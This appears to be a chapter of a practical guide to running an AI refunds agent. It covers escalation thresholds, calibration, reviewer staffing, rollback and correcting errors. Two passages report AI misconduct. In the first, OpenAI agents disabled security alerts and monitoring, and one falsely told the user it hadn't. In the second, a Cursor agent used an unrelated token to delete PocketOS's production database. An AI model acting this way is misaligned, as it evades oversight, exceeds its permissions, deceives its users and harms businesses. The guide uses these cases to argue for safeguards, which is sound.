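In a February 2024 press release, the payments company Klarna published unusually detailed figures for its AI assistant. According to Klarna, the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, which was two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and did the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents. It also reported that customers resolved their issues in under 2 minutes, down from 11, that repeat enquiries fell by 25 per cent, and that customer satisfaction matched that of human staff. Klarna expected the assistant to improve profit by $40 million in 2024.

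These figures cover volume, speed, cost and some aspects of quality. But in May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost when organising the work, which led to "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people for remote customer service so that customers could always reach a person.

Siemiatkowski didn't say which measure had revealed the problem, and Klarna published no figures for it. The original satisfaction comparison may have been part of the problem. If the assistant took the easier two-thirds of chats and people took the rest, equal scores would mean people did as well on harder chats. An average would also reveal little about the minority of customers with complicated problems, who had the most to lose when they couldn't easily reach a person.

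Klarna kept using its AI assistant, so accounts that describe the company as abandoning AI overstate the change. In November 2025 the company put the assistant's work at the equivalent of 853 full-time agents. Klarna did make a person available and give quality more weight against cost.

### A review meeting that can change something

KPIs are of little use if managers look at them once a month but don't act on them. The refunds review should include the owner, a reviewer who has read that month's cases, the engineer who maintains the agent and someone from customer service who hears the complaints. It should also include someone from finance or audit whose bonus doesn't depend on the agent's savings. The owner must have the authority to act in the meeting without seeking approval from an outside committee.

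Half an hour a month is enough for the figures if the group agrees in advance what will happen when one crosses a threshold. The retailer might start with these:

| Trigger | Default action |
|---|---|
| 17 errors in a weekly sample, or 14 in two weeks out of three | Check the case mix and reviewers within a day; if neither explains it, send the affected type of case to people |
| More than 1.5% of a week's decisions reversed within 60 days | Test the reviewers with seeded errors and lower the $200 limit until the cause is clear |
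| Resolution rate below 80% | Read 50 abandoned and 50 reopened cases |
| Reviewers work more than 110 of their 120 hours, two weeks running | Limit the agent's intake or add reviewers |
| Any payment above the limit without approval, or customer data sent to the wrong person | Pause the agent at once and meet the same day |

The default action goes ahead unless the owner writes down a reason to do something else. This makes the owner accountable for any decision not to act, which is useful when the agent is saving money and everyone would prefer to wait another month. The first and last triggers need action before the monthly meeting, so whoever is on duty needs the authority to act on them.

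The retailer can also restore an earlier version of the model or instructions, correct a rule, enlarge the sample or drop a KPI that no longer tracks quality. The meeting should begin with a few cases, including a customer who gave up and one whom the agent wrongly refused. Those attending should also check whether last month's action worked. Before anyone adopts a new target, the engineer can replay old requests to see whether the agent could reach it within the rules. If it couldn't, the retailer should change the target before adopting it, so that it doesn't give the agent a reason to break the rules.

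## Exceptions and who decides them

Even carefully written refund rules won't cover every customer request. Exceptions include requests the rules don't mention, such as the gift recipient's request to have the refund for the cracked kettle put on her own card, and cases the retailer reserves for a person. The retailer has to decide which cases the agent should escalate, who should answer them and how much reviewer time to set aside.

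### Exceptions, errors, incidents and approvals

An error is a wrong result, such as refusing a refund that the rules allow. An incident is a harmful event, such as sending one customer's address to another. When the agent meets an exception, nothing has gone wrong yet. An error follows only if the agent guesses wrong or a person decides the case wrongly. A retailer that counts exceptions as failures will encourage its developer to reduce them, and the quickest way to do that is to let the agent guess.

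An exception also differs from a routine approval, although software often handles the two the same way. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines a human checkpoint as a pause to obtain permission, clarification or other input. Giving permission usually takes less work than giving clarification. The reviewer of the $340 coffee machine needs about three minutes, but whoever decides the gift case might need ten, because they have to find out who paid and consider whether fraudsters could exploit the answer before choosing one. The retailer should count exceptions and approvals separately, because a high number of exceptions suggests gaps in the rules, while a high number of approvals may only mean that customers are returning expensive goods.

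### Five kinds of exception

| Kind | Example | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | A gift recipient wants the refund on her own card | The owner, or a reviewer she authorises |
| Conflicting rules | The sale terms rule out refunds, but the damage rule promises one | Someone responsible for both rules |
| Low confidence | A blurred photograph shows either a crack or a reflection | Any trained reviewer |
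| Reserved decision | A parent reports that the kettle burned a child | A named person in the safety team |
| Request to depart from a rule | A customer who was in hospital asks for a refund on day 34 of a 30-day period | Someone with authority to waive the rule |

More information about the case usually resolves only exceptions caused by low confidence. A second photograph may show whether the kettle is cracked. Neither a photograph nor a more capable model can settle whether the retailer wants to pay gift recipients directly, because nobody has decided.

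An agent can easily miss a request for an exception to a rule. For example, it may correctly apply a 30-day limit and refuse a customer who missed the deadline because they were in hospital. To escalate the case, the agent has to recognise that the customer knows the rule and wants someone to waive it. The agent shouldn't grant the waiver itself, because other customers would soon falsely claim to have been in hospital.

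Some cases fit more than one kind of exception. If the burned child's parent writes on day 34, the safety team should see the message before anyone considers the deadline.

### What triggers an escalation

Fixed rules are the most predictable trigger for escalation. The harness can escalate every request for a different card, and an engineer can test that rule before using it. But they cover only the cases somebody foresaw. A rule that searches for the word "injury" will miss a message saying the lid came off and scalded a toddler.

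An agent that escalates cases when it is uncertain can catch ones that nobody foresaw, but only if it detects a problem. The agent that counted the return period from the wrong date gave no sign of doubt in any of its 150 wrong refusals. An automated check doesn't depend on the agent's doubt. For example, a second model might compare the photograph with the product listing and escalate the case if they don't match, even when the agent was ready to pay. However, false alarms from such a check take up reviewers' time.

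A customer's objection can supply facts that no software has, such as that the courier left the parcel at the wrong flat. But objections come after the decision, and few customers object to receiving too much. Some people with good claims give up at the first refusal, and practised fraudsters object every time. An objection is therefore a good reason for a person to review the case, but weak evidence that the agent was wrong.

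Decisions reserved for people need a fixed rule, preferably backed by an automated check that recognises different wordings. The retailer shouldn't leave the agent to judge whether a burn is serious enough for the safety team. When no rule covers a case, the retailer mostly has to rely on the agent to recognise that it should ask.

### How often agents stop to ask

The best data on this from ordinary use comes from Anthropic's autonomy study. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

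This is encouraging, since hard tasks probably leave more questions open. But the figures don't measure whether the agent needed to ask its questions. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent presents a plan before starting work, may affect the figures.

The agent stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21 per cent, to clarify a vague request in 13 per cent, to ask for missing passwords or access in 12 per cent, and to seek approval in 11 per cent. Only the choices and the vague requests, about half the total, closely resemble exceptions in a refunds queue. A programmer at the keyboard can also answer in seconds, whereas a refunds reviewer has to open an unfamiliar case.

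### Whether agents ask about the right things

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this with 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five pieces of information removed or made unclear. One task was to count "quick" pit stops, with no definition of quick. Another was about schools in northern California but named southern ones. Agents could find most of the gaps only by starting work. They could then question a simulated colleague, who answered only if the question concerned a real gap.

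The researchers measured precision, the share of questions that addressed a real gap, and recall, the share of gaps the agent asked about. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80 per cent but a precision of 8 per cent. They combined the two with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either figure is low and is 14.5 per cent in this example.

In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91 per cent of the database tasks when it had all the information, but only 39 per cent when it had to ask for what was missing. GPT-5.4 asked for 23 per cent of the missing details and solved 17 per cent of the tasks. Newer models do much better. In Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77 and the leader, Muse Wonder 1.0, scores 80.

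Every task in this test contains gaps, and the instructions tell the agent that a person is available to help. In a refunds queue where 95 per cent of cases need no help, the agent also has to know when not to ask. Recent agents seem weaker at this. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), nine agents carried out web tasks for simulated users, who described what they wanted in their own words and often left out requirements. Only 24 per cent of the agents' 609 questions concerned an omitted requirement. GPT-6 Astra performed worse when users phrased the requests themselves, and requiring it to ask a question wasn't enough to restore its performance.

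Setting a minimum number of questions has a similar drawback. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) studied agents that turn requests into database queries and found that they often stopped asking questions too early. Making them continue improved their results. But when told to ask ten questions, the agents asked an average of 4.8 that addressed known ambiguities, 2.9 about things that didn't matter, and 1.8 that the user couldn't answer.

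The retailer can measure precision and recall on its own cases. Suppose the agent escalates 500 cases in a week and reviewers judge that 200 of them needed a person. A random sample of the other cases suggests that the agent decided another 50 cases itself that it should have escalated. Its precision is then 200/500, or 40 per cent, and its recall is 200/250, or 80 per cent. The 300 unnecessary escalations would take up more of the reviewers' time, but one of the 50 missed cases might involve the burned child.

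### The cost of asking and the cost of being wrong

When an escalation depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong, the retailer can calculate the threshold for escalating. The method comes from C. K. Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers on machines that recognise printed characters. Chow let the machine reject a character it couldn't read reliably instead of guessing. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes the rule as rejecting an item if the probability of the most likely answer is below a set threshold.

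To apply this to refunds, let p be the chance that the agent's decision is wrong and L the loss if it is. Let r be the cost of a review and h the chance that the reviewer decides wrongly. If the agent decides the case, the expected loss is pL. If it escalates, the retailer pays r and still has an expected loss of hL from human error. Escalation is cheaper when

pL > r + hL,

and dividing by L gives

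p > r/L + h.

Suppose a wrong decision costs $120 and reviewers are wrong in 1 per cent of cases. A review costs $6, made up of $5 for ten minutes of a reviewer's time and $1 for the effect of the delay on the customer. The threshold is 6/120 + 0.01 = 0.06, so the agent should escalate when its chance of error is above 6 per cent. At exactly 6 per cent, escalating and not escalating both cost $7.20 on average.

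The threshold falls as the sum at stake rises, from 16 per cent for a $40 loss to 1.6 per cent for a $1,000 loss. It never falls below the reviewers' error rate, so if the agent is less likely than a reviewer to be wrong, escalating will add errors however large the payment is. The retailer may still want a person to decide certain cases because someone has to answer for them. It should reserve those decisions openly instead of adjusting the threshold until they are escalated.

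Reviewers may make errors in more than 1 per cent of escalated cases, because these cases are harder than average and a reviewer who sees the agent's preferred answer may accept it too readily. If reviewers decide 10 per cent of escalated cases wrongly, the threshold rises from 6 to 15 per cent.

The formula doesn't apply when rules are missing or conflict. The agent can't estimate its chance of deciding the gift case wrongly until someone at the retailer settles what the right decision is.

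### When the agent's confidence is wrong

Chow's rule gives the lowest cost if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* considers impossible in practice. But they don't have to be exact because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the decision depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls. With a 6 per cent threshold, it doesn't matter whether the true chance of error is 1 or 3 per cent.

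An agent's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right. Suppose the agent reports 97 per cent confidence on 500 refunds a week but is right on only 90 per cent of them. The reported 3 per cent chance of error is below the threshold for escalation, so the agent decides them all. Each decision has an expected loss of $12, compared with $7.20 for escalating it, so the retailer loses an extra $2,400 a week.

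Too little confidence can be just as expensive. If the agent is right in 98 per cent of 500 cases but reports only 90 per cent confidence, it escalates them all. The retailer then pays $7.20 a case to avoid an expected loss of $2.40. This wastes $2,400 a week and takes up 83 hours of the reviewers' time.

Overconfidence seems to be more common. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models estimate whether solutions to 100 programming tasks were correct. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated an average 73 per cent chance of success for solutions written by the same model, but only 35 per cent succeeded. Estimates made partway through a task usually fell as work continued, but they fell by about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones. A sudden loss of confidence would therefore have been a poor trigger for escalation.

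The retailer can correct for overconfidence by checking how often the agent is right at each level of reported confidence. If reviewers read 200 random cases in which the agent reported 97 per cent confidence and find 20 wrong, the retailer should treat 97 per cent as 90 per cent and escalate such cases. The check needs a fairly large sample, because with 10 errors in 100 cases the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18 per cent, on either side of the threshold.

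Recalibration can't help if the agent reports similar confidence for right and wrong answers. Kaddour and colleagues found that, for GPT-5.2-Codex, a successful solution received a higher confidence estimate than a failed one 58 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Adjusting the estimates made them almost perfectly calibrated on average but could not improve this ranking. In the extreme case, where confidence is unrelated to correctness, a refunds agent with a 2 per cent error rate would be assigned a 2 per cent chance of error in every case after recalibration, and would never escalate a $120 decision.

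Asking a model to look for faults can reduce its overconfidence. When Kaddour and colleagues told models to search for bugs before estimating a solution's chance of success, the share of failed solutions that received a confident prediction of success fell from 72 to 45 per cent. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction mostly lowered all estimates by a similar amount. For Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, estimates fell more for failed solutions than for successful ones, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

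Training may also help. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for confidence that matched the final result of the task. The average gap between confidence and success fell from 42 to less than 12 percentage points. The trained agent's confidence at its first step indicated which tasks it was likely to fail, but its confidence was less reliable for distinguishing good and bad attempts at the same task.

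Even a well-calibrated agent may escalate at the wrong point. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models decisions about loans, hotel bookings, online comments and films, along with a figure for how accurate a prediction was likely to be. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half its cases, which was 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 91 per cent for GPT-5-nano, a model from the same family. Replacing one model with another could therefore greatly change the number of escalations even if the retailer's rules stayed the same.

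Telling the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as an escalation, and giving them more time to reason, raised GPT-5-mini's share of cost-effective choices from 65 to 87 per cent. A small model trained to work through the calculation chose correctly almost every time, but only about 84 per cent of the time when it wasn't given the accuracy figure. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but the agent doesn't need to do the arithmetic. The harness can take a recalibrated estimate, look up the size of the refund and apply the threshold.

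### Staffing the queue

If 10,000 requests arrive in a week and the agent escalates 5 per cent, reviewers have 500 cases to decide, which take 83 hours at ten minutes each. If the agent escalates 8 per cent, the cases take 133 hours. The four reviewers together have 105 hours left after routine approvals, so an increase of three percentage points gives them more cases than they have time to decide.

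Long delays begin before the team runs out of hours. *Queue & AI* (2026) models human review of AI work as a queue in which

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × s.

Here ρ is the reviewers' load, meaning the share of their available time that the cases need. The variability of review times is c, their standard deviation divided by their average. The average time the team takes per case is s. In a 30-hour working week, 105 hours of review is equivalent to 3.5 people, so the team can finish a ten-minute case every 2.9 minutes. With c set at 1, the waits are:

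| Escalated cases a week | Hours of review | Load | Average wait in working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 83 | 79% | 11 minutes |
| 550 | 92 | 87% | 20 minutes |
| 600 | 100 | 95% | 57 minutes |
| 620 | 103 | 98% | 3 hours |
| 800 | 133 | 127% | Keeps growing; 28 more hours of backlog each week |

Going from 500 to 550 cases adds nine minutes to the average wait, but going from 600 to 620 adds two hours. Cases arrive unevenly, and reviewers need spare time to clear the backlog after a busy spell. At 98 per cent load they have very little, so a backlog from Monday morning may last for days. Reviewers can't use quiet spells to get ahead, because they can't decide cases that haven't arrived.

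These waits are approximate, since the formula treats the team as one fast reviewer and assumes random arrivals. They also apply only if the reviewers do nothing else. If the reviewers spend 20 hours a week reading a sample of 400 finished cases, only 85 hours remain for escalations, and 500 escalated cases would fill 98 per cent of that time. The retailer might then be tempted to drop the sampling.

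Larger teams need proportionally less spare capacity. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) cites the square-root staffing principle, a 1981 result by Shlomo Halfin and Ward Whitt. In its usual form, the principle is that the spare capacity a large service needs grows with the square root of its workload, so four times as many cases require only about twice the spare capacity. A retailer with several AI workers could therefore benefit from sharing reviewers between them, if the reviewers understand what each one does.

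Another option is to escalate less when the queue is long. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) counts the delay to other cases as part of the cost of each escalation. If adding a refund to the queue causes $6 of delay to other customers, the cost of escalating it doubles to $12 and the threshold for a $120 decision rises from 6 to 11 per cent. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) reports that the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can change its agents' escalation thresholds when staff are short.

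This is efficient, but a customer whose blurred photograph would go to a person on an ordinary Tuesday gets an automated refusal in the week after Christmas. The retailer should adjust the threshold only for low-confidence cases and set a maximum in advance. Reserved decisions should go to a person however long the queue is.

### What an escalation must carry

The person who receives an escalation usually knows nothing about the case. If the agent sends only "Customer requests alternative refund method, please advise", the reviewer has to repeat its research. For the gift kettle, a useful escalation would contain:

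| Item | Gift kettle |
|---|---|
| Question | May I refund $64 to a card that did not pay for the order? |
| Evidence | The order record, the photograph and the gift message; no earlier claim by the buyer or the recipient |
| Options | Refund the recipient's card, refund the buyer's card, or offer store credit |
| Deadline | 5 p.m. tomorrow, when the retailer's promised response time ends |
| What is paused | The payment; the agent has already sent a returns label |

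Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* similarly recommends that a request describe the action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the steps the agent has already taken. The reasoning is useful but should come after the evidence, so that the reviewer can form a view before reading it. Reviewers should also be free to give an answer that isn't among the options.

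The agent should pause only the work that depends on the answer. In Wang and colleagues' mathematical model, several agents share one person's help, and each can search for missing information, ask the person for it or continue with other parts of its task. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because the person can answer while the agent keeps working. It can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

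Each failed search for a missing receipt makes another search less worthwhile, because it makes it more likely that the receipt isn't there. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the retailer's records contain the receipt, and that each search would find it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 25 per cent chance of success. After one failure, the next search has a 17 per cent chance, and after two failures, the chance is 10 per cent.

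Wang and colleagues also show that the best order for answering questions depends on everything in the queue, so no system that scores each case separately can always find it. Their method cut total costs by 18 to 31 per cent on average compared with three standard rules for deciding when to ask. The model assumes that people always answer correctly and that the agents know their chances of finding information. A retailer could get some of the benefit by answering urgent questions first and letting agents withdraw questions they no longer need answered.

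### When nobody answers

Without a time limit, an unanswered question can leave an agent waiting indefinitely. AWS advises organisations to pass the question to a second reviewer after a set time, or to fall back on a safe default. The retailer has to choose that default for each kind of exception. Refusing the refund protects the retailer's money, but the customer then loses out because the retailer is short of staff. For the gift kettle, a better default would be to alert the owner and tell the recipient that a decision will take another day.

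The time limit for review should depend on how long the action remains reversible. Besanson (2026) argues in *SARC* that a person must be able to respond within that period. For example, if a suspicious payment can be cancelled for only thirty minutes, an average wait of an hour is too long. When the queue is too slow, Besanson proposes adding staff, escalating fewer cases or denying the action by default.

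Some agents go ahead when nobody answers their questions. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can ask the user a question in Codex, the company's coding tool, while it continues with unrelated work. If the user doesn't reply, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate and otherwise waits. This seems reasonable when the question is what to name a file. A refunds agent could do the same with a small, low-confidence case if it told the customer how to object. But it should never treat silence as permission to make a reserved decision or waive a rule.

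### Turning repeated exceptions into rules

If 40 gift recipients a week ask for refunds on their own cards, reviewers spend nearly seven hours answering the same question. Once they have given the same answer many times, the owner should consider making it a rule. The owner can start from the reviewers' decisions if each record includes the reason as well as the outcome. If two reviewers refund gift recipients' cards and the other two offer store credit, the owner will also see from the records that the retailer has been treating similar customers differently.

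Agreement among reviewers doesn't prove that their answer is right. They may copy one another, and a fraudulent gift claim may be discovered only when the buyer disputes it two months later. Before adopting the rule, the owner should check what happened after the earlier decisions, and the engineer should test the rule on old cases to see which decisions it would change.

The new rule should also be narrower than the pattern that suggested it. It might cover only gifts worth up to $100, if the order includes a gift message and the buyer has not already claimed a refund. Other gifts would remain exceptions. Fraudsters may discover that they can now get a refund sent to a new card by saying the item was a gift, so reviewers should sample these refunds more heavily for the first few months.

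### When a one-time permission becomes standing

A rule can also develop without anyone deciding to make one. Suppose a reviewer answers the gift escalation with "Yes, that's fine", approving that one refund. The agent saves a note that refunds to other cards are acceptable, without recording the case or her reasons, and retrieves it when handling similar cases. A month later it has sent 60 refunds to cards that hadn't been used for the purchases, some of them to thieves who had obtained other people's order numbers.

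In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which agents interpreted routine instructions in a similarly broad way, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In one, an agent had been told not to send messages while searching a chat history. During a later repair, it treated that instruction as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. In the other, an agent removed a monitoring connection while making a program match a reference version, then falsely told the user it hadn't.

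Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, a question they should have escalated, but they settled it themselves. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

Two incidents don't show how common this is, and newer models may be better at staying within their instructions. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the retailer's volume, even a rare misreading could recur many times before anyone noticed.

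A safer design keeps one-time permissions out of the agent's memory. When the reviewer approves the gift refund, the harness can record the case number, amount, card and expiry time, allow that single payment, and delete the permission. The reviewer's screen could offer two choices, "this case only" and "suggest a rule", with the first as the default. A suggested rule would go to the owner and take effect only if she adopted it.

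Any change to monitoring, logs or spending limits should be a reserved decision, meaning that the harness blocks the agent from making it unless a named person has authorised that specific change. An agent told to keep quiet during a search then could not change the security team's alerts, however it interpreted the instruction.

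## Correcting errors after the fact

Suppose the retailer has adopted the narrow gift rule, which lets the agent refund a gift to the recipient's own card. A month later, an engineer updates the payment tool, and the new version ignores the card the agent selects and sends the refund to the card used to buy the gift. Each week, about 50 recipients don't get their refunds. The money goes to the buyers, who didn't ask for it and also get an email about the present they gave.

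"Correction" can refer to four tasks here. The owner stops the error by sending gift refunds back to reviewers. She repairs its effects by paying the recipients and asking the buyers to return the money. The retailer can compensate recipients for any remaining harm, such as a late fee for someone who was counting on the refund. To prevent a repeat, the engineer fixes the tool and adds a check that the card paid is the card selected.

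A retailer can easily do one of these and neglect the rest:

| What someone does | What remains |
|---|---|
| The engineer restores the old tool | Recipients from earlier weeks are still waiting for their money, and the next update may bring the fault back |
| Customer service pays each recipient who complains | The tool misdirects 50 more refunds a week, and recipients who don't complain get nothing |
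| Marketing sends every gift recipient a $10 voucher | The retailer still owes the refunds, and the fault continues |

Everyone in the first column can truthfully say they corrected the error. The owner should keep the incident open until each of the four tasks has a person and a date, or a written reason why nobody needs to do it.

### The cost of finding out late

Gift refunds are 0.5 per cent of the agent's cases. If nobody notices the fault for three weeks, the number of wrong refunds is

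cases per week × error rate × weeks to detection = 10,000 × 0.005 × 3 = 150.

The refunds average $50, so the retailer has sent $7,500 to the wrong people and owes the same amount to the right ones. If the tool keeps paying gift refunds for another week while engineers look for the cause, the number of misdirected refunds will reach 200, so it makes sense to stop the error before diagnosing it.

Halving the detection time reduces the total number of errors as much as halving the error rate, and it is often easier. The new tool misdirects every gift refund, so someone who checked five against the bank's records on the day of the update would have found the fault.

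The sum assumes a steady error rate. Fraudsters who discover a fault that favours them may double their claims each week, in which case 50 wrong refunds in the first week would grow to a total of 350 by the end of the third. The sum also leaves out how much harm each error does.

### Rollback and compensating actions

The retailer can roll back its own case record, but it can't roll back a buyer's bank account. For that it needs a compensating action, which is a second action that offsets the first. It asks for the money back, and both transfers stay on the buyer's statement. Nothing offsets the email, because the buyer now knows that her sister returned the kettle.

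*Task-State Governance* (2026), which proposes a way to control agents that operate ordinary desktop software, similarly sorts actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible. The proposed undo screen previews which steps it would restore and marks the effects it can't offset. A plain "undo" button would suggest that everything is restored, including those effects.

Resetting an agent does not undo what it has already done. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which a developer can always cut back to an earlier point, from its effects on the outside world, which may be only partly reversible. If the engineer deletes the gift refund from the agent's context, the agent will proceed as if it had never paid, but the buyer will still have the money.

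Compensating actions come from database research. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem considered transactions that run for hours. A database that locked every record until such a transaction finished would hold up everyone else, so they proposed splitting it into steps that each finish separately, and pairing each step T with a compensating step C. They called the result a saga. If a saga fails after its third step, the system runs

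T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁.

For a gift refund, the steps might be to mark the item as returned, pay the recipient and send a confirmation. The compensating steps run in reverse order because later steps can depend on earlier ones. For example, the retailer needs the return record to identify the payment, so it should recover the payment before canceling the record.

Garcia-Molina and Salem accepted that releasing the locks lets other people see and use the result of a finished step before the system compensates for it. The compensating step doesn't undo what those people have done with the result. For example, a warehouse worker may already have put the replacement for the "returned" kettle on a van.

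### Agents built to undo their work

Several research systems apply these ideas to agents. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM writes the compensating actions when it builds a workflow and runs them in reverse order if the workflow fails. STRATUS, which repairs cloud computing services, keeps a stack of the actions it has taken, and a separate undo agent reverses them if a repair makes things worse. *POLAR* works out the recovery steps before the action, so that a reviewer can inspect them before approving it. With such a system, the refunds reviewers could see "recovery: ask the buyer to return $50" and judge how likely that is to succeed.

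The STRATUS paper reports that STRATUS fixed faults planted in two sets of trial systems at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents did. The tests compared whole systems, so the result doesn't show how much undo contributed. A fix counted as a success if the test service recovered, and because these were tests, no customers had acted on the mistakes in the meantime.

Rollback mechanisms are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found one in only 27 of 435 works. That count includes systems that only revert a stored fact or undo a half-finished task. Mechanisms that reverse an outside effect, such as a payment or a deletion, are even rarer.

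An agent that rewinds itself also needs to retain some of what happened. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent and its working environment to an earlier checkpoint but keeps a memory of the failed attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) treats what should survive a rollback as an explicit design choice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that restoring a checkpoint can repeat an action in the outside world unless the system records which actions it has already released. For refunds, the most important fact to keep is that the money has already been sent.

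The same danger arises without any rollback when the payment system fails to reply. The agent can't tell whether the payment went through, and if it tries again it may pay twice. Jarmak describes the standard remedy: record a unique ID for the payment before sending it, and reuse that ID on every retry. The payment system can then detect the repeat and return the earlier result. If it doesn't support such IDs, somebody has to check with the bank before the agent retries.

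Planarian, another system that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* covers, takes snapshots of local files and records a compensating action for each remote change. It still depends on those actions existing and succeeding, and an agent's designer can't guarantee either when another company runs the service.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings and payments. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026), by its founder, Jer Crane, describes in detail how the company lost its database. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent from Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. When the agent found a mismatch in login credentials, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

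The agent searched for an API token, a string that works as a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, unaware that it also permitted deletions. The agent used it to send a single request, and Railway's system deleted the volume, which held the live database, without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, adds that the staging and production volumes had the same name.

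The volume's backups seemed to have been lost with it, so PocketOS restored the newest copy Crane could find, which was three months old. On Saturday, the rental businesses had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars, so Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some newer customers had no account in the restored database, though the payment company was still billing them.

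Railway still had a copy of the data because it keeps disaster backups at a separate site, as Abdelwahab explains in the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had deleted the data through an old route into Railway's system, which made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. On Sunday he wrote that Railway's chief executive had stepped in and restored the data within 30 minutes, as Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

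The restoration was therefore quick, and most of the delay came before it began. A recovery plan should name the person who knows where the last copy is and has the authority to restore it, and include a way to reach them on weekends.

Railway already gave customers who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion. To prevent similar losses, it extended this window to deletions made by software. Restoring a backup could not make up for the Saturday the rental businesses lost, and neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions compensation for them.

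The outcome also depended on how the agent deleted the data. Another customer, who had erased data with a command inside the database, asked for the same rescue in a thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The reply was that the two cases were very different, because Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a whole volume. Jarmak generally advises keeping the means of recovery outside the failure domain, which is the set of things that one fault can destroy together. That set includes any backup that the agent's own credentials can delete.

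### What the agent's explanation is worth

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, and many news reports repeated it.

The agent's explanation is weak evidence of the cause. A language model composes it after the event from the text available to it, which here included the safety rules and a question about what it had done wrong. It might have given much the same reply whatever had led to the deletion. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises caution about details that came from the chatbot. Railway's record of the request and the file that contained the token are far better evidence.

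An explanation can still help the engineer decide where to look. Jarmak describes testing a suspected cause by changing only that and seeing whether the failure disappears. For the gift refunds, the engineer can replay a misdirected case in a test system using the old payment tool. If the money goes to the recipient, the update is the likely cause.

Jarmak also proposes that when an agent reports work as finished, the work should be checked, and should count as complete only once independent evidence confirms it. This applies to repairs as well. If the refunds agent reports that it has paid all 150 recipients, somebody in finance should confirm the payments in the bank's records.

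### Looking back for other cases

A look-back searches the records for other errors with the same cause as a known one. The earlier query for refusals counted from the purchase date was a look-back. After a reviewer notices a misdirected gift refund in a sample, the engineer finds the date of the tool update in the change log, searches for every refund since then in which the card selected differs from the card paid, and finds 150.

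The first list may be incomplete, so reviewers should also check cases just outside it. They could read 30 gift refunds from the fortnight before the update, in case the fault is older than it seems, and 30 other refunds to cards that hadn't paid for the order. They might find that the tool also misdirects refunds when a bank has replaced a customer's lost card, which would add non-gift orders to the list.

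None of this works if the log contains only "refund sent". The retailer has to record both cards at the time and should keep the original log even if the agent also writes a shorter summary. Jarmak points out that once a system overwrites a record with a summary, nobody can recover what the summary left out.

The retailer should then contact everyone on the list. If it pays only those who complain, the other customers never learn that they had a claim.

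### Getting the correction into the agent

Telling the agent about its mistake may change nothing after that conversation ends. A lasting correction has to change its instructions, its tools, the rules in the harness or the model:

| What changes | Example | What it might break |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Confirm the card before paying" | The agent asks every customer to confirm, and more of them give up |
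| Tool | Restore the code that passes on the selected card | Another feature that relies on the new version |
| Harness rule | Block a payment if the two cards differ | Valid refunds to customers whose bank has replaced their card |
| Model | Move to a version that follows instructions more closely | Decisions on any type of case |

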